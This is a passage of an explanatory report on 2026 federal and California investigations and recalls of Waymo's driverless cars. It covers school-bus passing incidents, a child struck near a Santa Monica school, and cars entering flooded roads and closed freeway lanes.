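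By mid-January the district had confirmed 24 violations. (Education Week gives 23 for about the same time.) About five of them happened in the eight weeks after the update, so it did not end the problem. The rate fell from 1.5 a week before the update to 0.6 a week after it, but schools were closed for part of those eight weeks, so the rate per school day fell by less. With numbers this small, the decline could partly be chance, and Waymo's mileage in Austin may also have changed.

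### A wrong answer from Michigan

On January 23, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own case (HWY26FH007) on the Austin incidents. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but cannot order a recall. In March, it published preliminary findings on one of the incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

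Shortly before eight in the morning on January 12, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road has no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

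In this case, the ADS held the car still and sent the right question to a person, who wrongly answered that there were no active signals to wait for. Waymo's recall had addressed a different fault, in which the ADS started the car moving to clear a path for the bus. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented this failure, because the system had been told it had no signals to wait for.

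Human error does not fully explain the incident. The ADS needed help to recognize the bus's signals even though all of them were displayed in clear weather and daylight. The system also let the car proceed after one mistaken answer from the agent, while the stop arms were in front of it. The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer, or why the answer was wrong.

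It also hasn't said whether remote assistance played a part in the other Austin incidents, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December what role remote assistance played at stopped buses. The NTSB intends to determine a probable cause and issue recommendations, but its investigation was still open in November 2026.

### The recall query

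NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on November 6, 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles, which International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) identifies as those with the fifth-generation system. That is 172 fewer than the recall covered, possibly because Waymo has retired some cars. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that the 2,895 vehicles make up nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns.

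Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query is meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the incidents that followed it. NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, PE25013, after almost 13 months without moving to an engineering analysis, and is continuing the investigation through the query.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's opening summary, which says the agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo cars passed buses with red lights flashing or a stop arm out. Of those it found during the preliminary evaluation, "a majority" happened after November 17, 2025. The summary lists eight citations from the Austin district but withholds the total number of incidents and the number Waymo reported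 as confidential. The district had counted three times as many violations as that by January, perhaps because the eight are only those issued since the fix, but the summary does not explain the difference.

NHTSA's statement that most of the violations came after the fix is hard to reconcile with the public record, in which 25 came before the fix was complete and about five in the two months after it. If NHTSA counted those 25, it must know of more than 25 later ones, for a total above 50. Most of the later violations would then have gone unreported in the press, and NHTSA probably learned of them from Waymo.

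The hotfix could have cut the rate of incidents considerably even though more incidents happened after it than before. Most of the fleet ran the faulty software for only about two months, while the period since the fix includes most of a school year. The number of incidents per stopped bus would show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA has not published that figure.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is only weak evidence of improvement, because a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, and schools close for the summer. The incident that Waymo calls the first known case of the fault did not lead to a citation. Waymo could have given the number of incidents since March instead, because its monitoring can detect a car passing a stopped bus whether or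 not anyone issues a ticket.

The query may lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall. If cars in the later incidents were still driving off to make way for buses, the hotfix did not correct the problem it was meant to fix. If the cause was more often a misread signal or a wrong answer from remote assistance, the hotfix may have worked as designed, and Waymo would have to correct faults that the recall did not cover.

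## How has NHTSA dealt with a struck child and with cars that entered closed roads?

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo told NHTSA the same day. On January 28, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. Between May and November, Waymo filed four recalls, three of them because its cars could enter flooded or closed roads.

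### Why NHTSA asks about caution

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the collision happened within two blocks of the school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The girl ran across the street toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV.

The NTSB, which is also investigating, gave a slightly different account in March, based on video from the car and a school camera. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign instead of double parking. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front, into the path of the Waymo car coming the other way. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was empty.

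According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

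NHTSA wants to know whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" before the girl came into view, when a driver would be deciding how fast to pass a row of stopped cars near a school. Once she appeared, any driver would have had little room to stop. NHTSA also plans to examine how the ADS is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what Waymo did after the impact. The NTSB reports that a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

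If the car had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would probably have stopped before reaching the girl. With equal braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance than stopping from 15 mph, because the distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and ending speeds (17² − 6² = 253, compared with 15² = 225). This is a rough estimate because the speeds are approximate.

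The Waymo car seems to have been under the speed limit when it hit the girl, but it may have been over a lower limit a moment earlier. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* reports that the city limits drivers to 15 mph in school zones when children are present. The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15 mph zone.

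In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, who had criticized Waymo over the utility pole, argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaotic drop-off or taken another route, avoiding the panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Waymo's model doesn't test this argument, because it places the human driver in the same situation, presumably already approaching at 17 mph, and so compares reactions but not the judgment used beforehand.

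William Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle initiative at the University of San Francisco, defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said Waymo cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. He and Koopman could both be right, because Riggs compares the car with how people often drive, while Koopman compares it with how they should drive.

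NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and how many times each car had driven through a school zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply is blank under each question. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Claims Journal listed both federal investigations in late November without reporting an outcome for either.

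### The comparison with human drivers

More broadly, Waymo defends itself by citing its overall safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. Quartz (2026) reported 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, over more than 220 million miles through March.

Research from outside the company supports the same conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order through 2024. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Their judgments were subjective,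 and they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Still, two different methods have found large reductions, so the claim is well supported for city streets.

Waymo has also used comparisons with human drivers when considering recalls. Before the school bus recall, one of its committees began to analyze the "comparative safety risk" of the fault. Waymo also discussed comparative risk with NHTSA before submitting its filing on gates and chains. In that filing, it said it was conducting the recall "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". With that wording, Waymo did not concede that the risk was unreasonable.

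The comparison matters when the choice is between running the service and suspending it. If a regulator took every Waymo car off the road over a rare fault, many passengers would switch to cars with human drivers, and some would probably be hurt. But the comparison is a much weaker argument against repairing the fault. A car model with an excellent crash record still needs a recall if its steering can lock, and the court rulings on defects consider the failure in question, regardless of how safe the vehicle is otherwise. Waymo can fix the fault, often within a few weeks, and keep the benefit of its good average.

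An average crash rate can also hide a weakness. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, which could offset poor performance in a rarer situation. Crash rates also leave out near misses, so they don't count a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, proposes judging a car by how a careful and competent driver would respond to the risks around it. This standard is close to the "competent driver" in NHTSA's first letter to Waymo, and it is more demanding than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

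The published averages are little help for freeways. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years studied, and a March 2026 version of Waymo's safety data page compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction zones

The four recalls of 2026 all covered thousands of vehicles, but Waymo had finished software for only two of them by the end of November, as far as its filings and the press accounts show:

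| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | New software and operating procedures |
| November | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| November | Failing to stay stopped for manual traffic control | 4,488 | New software |

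The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that entering such water could make a vehicle lose control. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its fifth- and sixth-generation cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. These measures protect the public only where Waymo predicts a flood, because the cars themselves are no better at handling one. NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

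The June recall dealt mainly with thirteen incidents. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its Safety Board decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and NHTSA dates the company's report to June 12, within the five-day deadline.

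Waymo said the ADS could either fail to recognize a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car trying to keep clear of merging traffic might treat a gap between cones as a safe path. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out" near where lanes were merging, which fits the second explanation. The school bus fault was similar, in that the ADS put keeping out of another vehicle's way, a reasonable aim, ahead of a more important one.

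The new software recognizes construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter one. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and had updated every affected vehicle by June 29.

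### Why Waymo needed a second recall

By October, cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision or an injury. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Long Beach Post, 2026) describes three cars entering an active construction closure on US 101 on November 5. On November 6, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on another Bay Area freeway and drove briefly on the shoulder until they blocked it.

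The closure on US 101 was the kind of hazard the June remedy was meant to handle. Every affected car had received that remedy more than four months earlier, and Waymo said new cars would get the latest software, so the remedy almost certainly failed there. It may still have helped, because the filings and press accounts list no incidents between late June and October, and Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by the fall. A fair comparison of the 11 incidents in about six weeks with the 13 in a similar period in the spring would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars encountered.

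The November recall is also broader than the June recall. It covers "closed freeway lanes", which may have no construction, and it includes the sixth-generation system, while the June recall named only the fifth. Some of the new incidents may therefore have involved situations the June software was not designed for. NHTSA had known since 2024 that Waymo cars sometimes entered construction zones, though on city streets.

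Press reports disagree on the size of the November recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, while a report listed by The Machine Record gives 3,871. The June recall also covered 3,871 vehicles, so someone may have copied the figure from there. Rivers's figure is more credible because Rivers cites the new filing's recall number and describes its contents.

The other November recall concerns police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car had probably stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer, and treated the instruction as over. A human driver would normally remember the officer and wait. Waymo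 completed the software update on November 6, before filing the recall on November 19.

### Protection while a remedy is unfinished

When a manufacturer recalls privately owned cars before it has a remedy, it can only warn the owners. Waymo can restrict its whole fleet at once, and it did so on the day of the flood incident. But Waymo also decides when to lift a restriction. It let cars back onto freeways after the April incidents, and seven of them drove into construction on May 18.

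Waymo's June 17 report to NHTSA described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Cars began returning to freeways on June 25, before Waymo publicly explained what the new software did in an amended report on July 2. NHTSA may have received the details privately before then. Neither version of the report mentions any federal approval for the return.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on November 11 as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

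The ban applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot test a fix on the state's freeways without a person in the car. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists three outside California: Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo announced on November 17 that it had paused freeway driving there too, the second halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Because a state can restrict driving only within its borders, the pause in those three areas is Waymo's own decision. The pause is also the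 interim remedy in Waymo's recall. Waymo would be the first to judge whether the new software was ready, though NHTSA would presumably object if the cars returned to freeways before it was.
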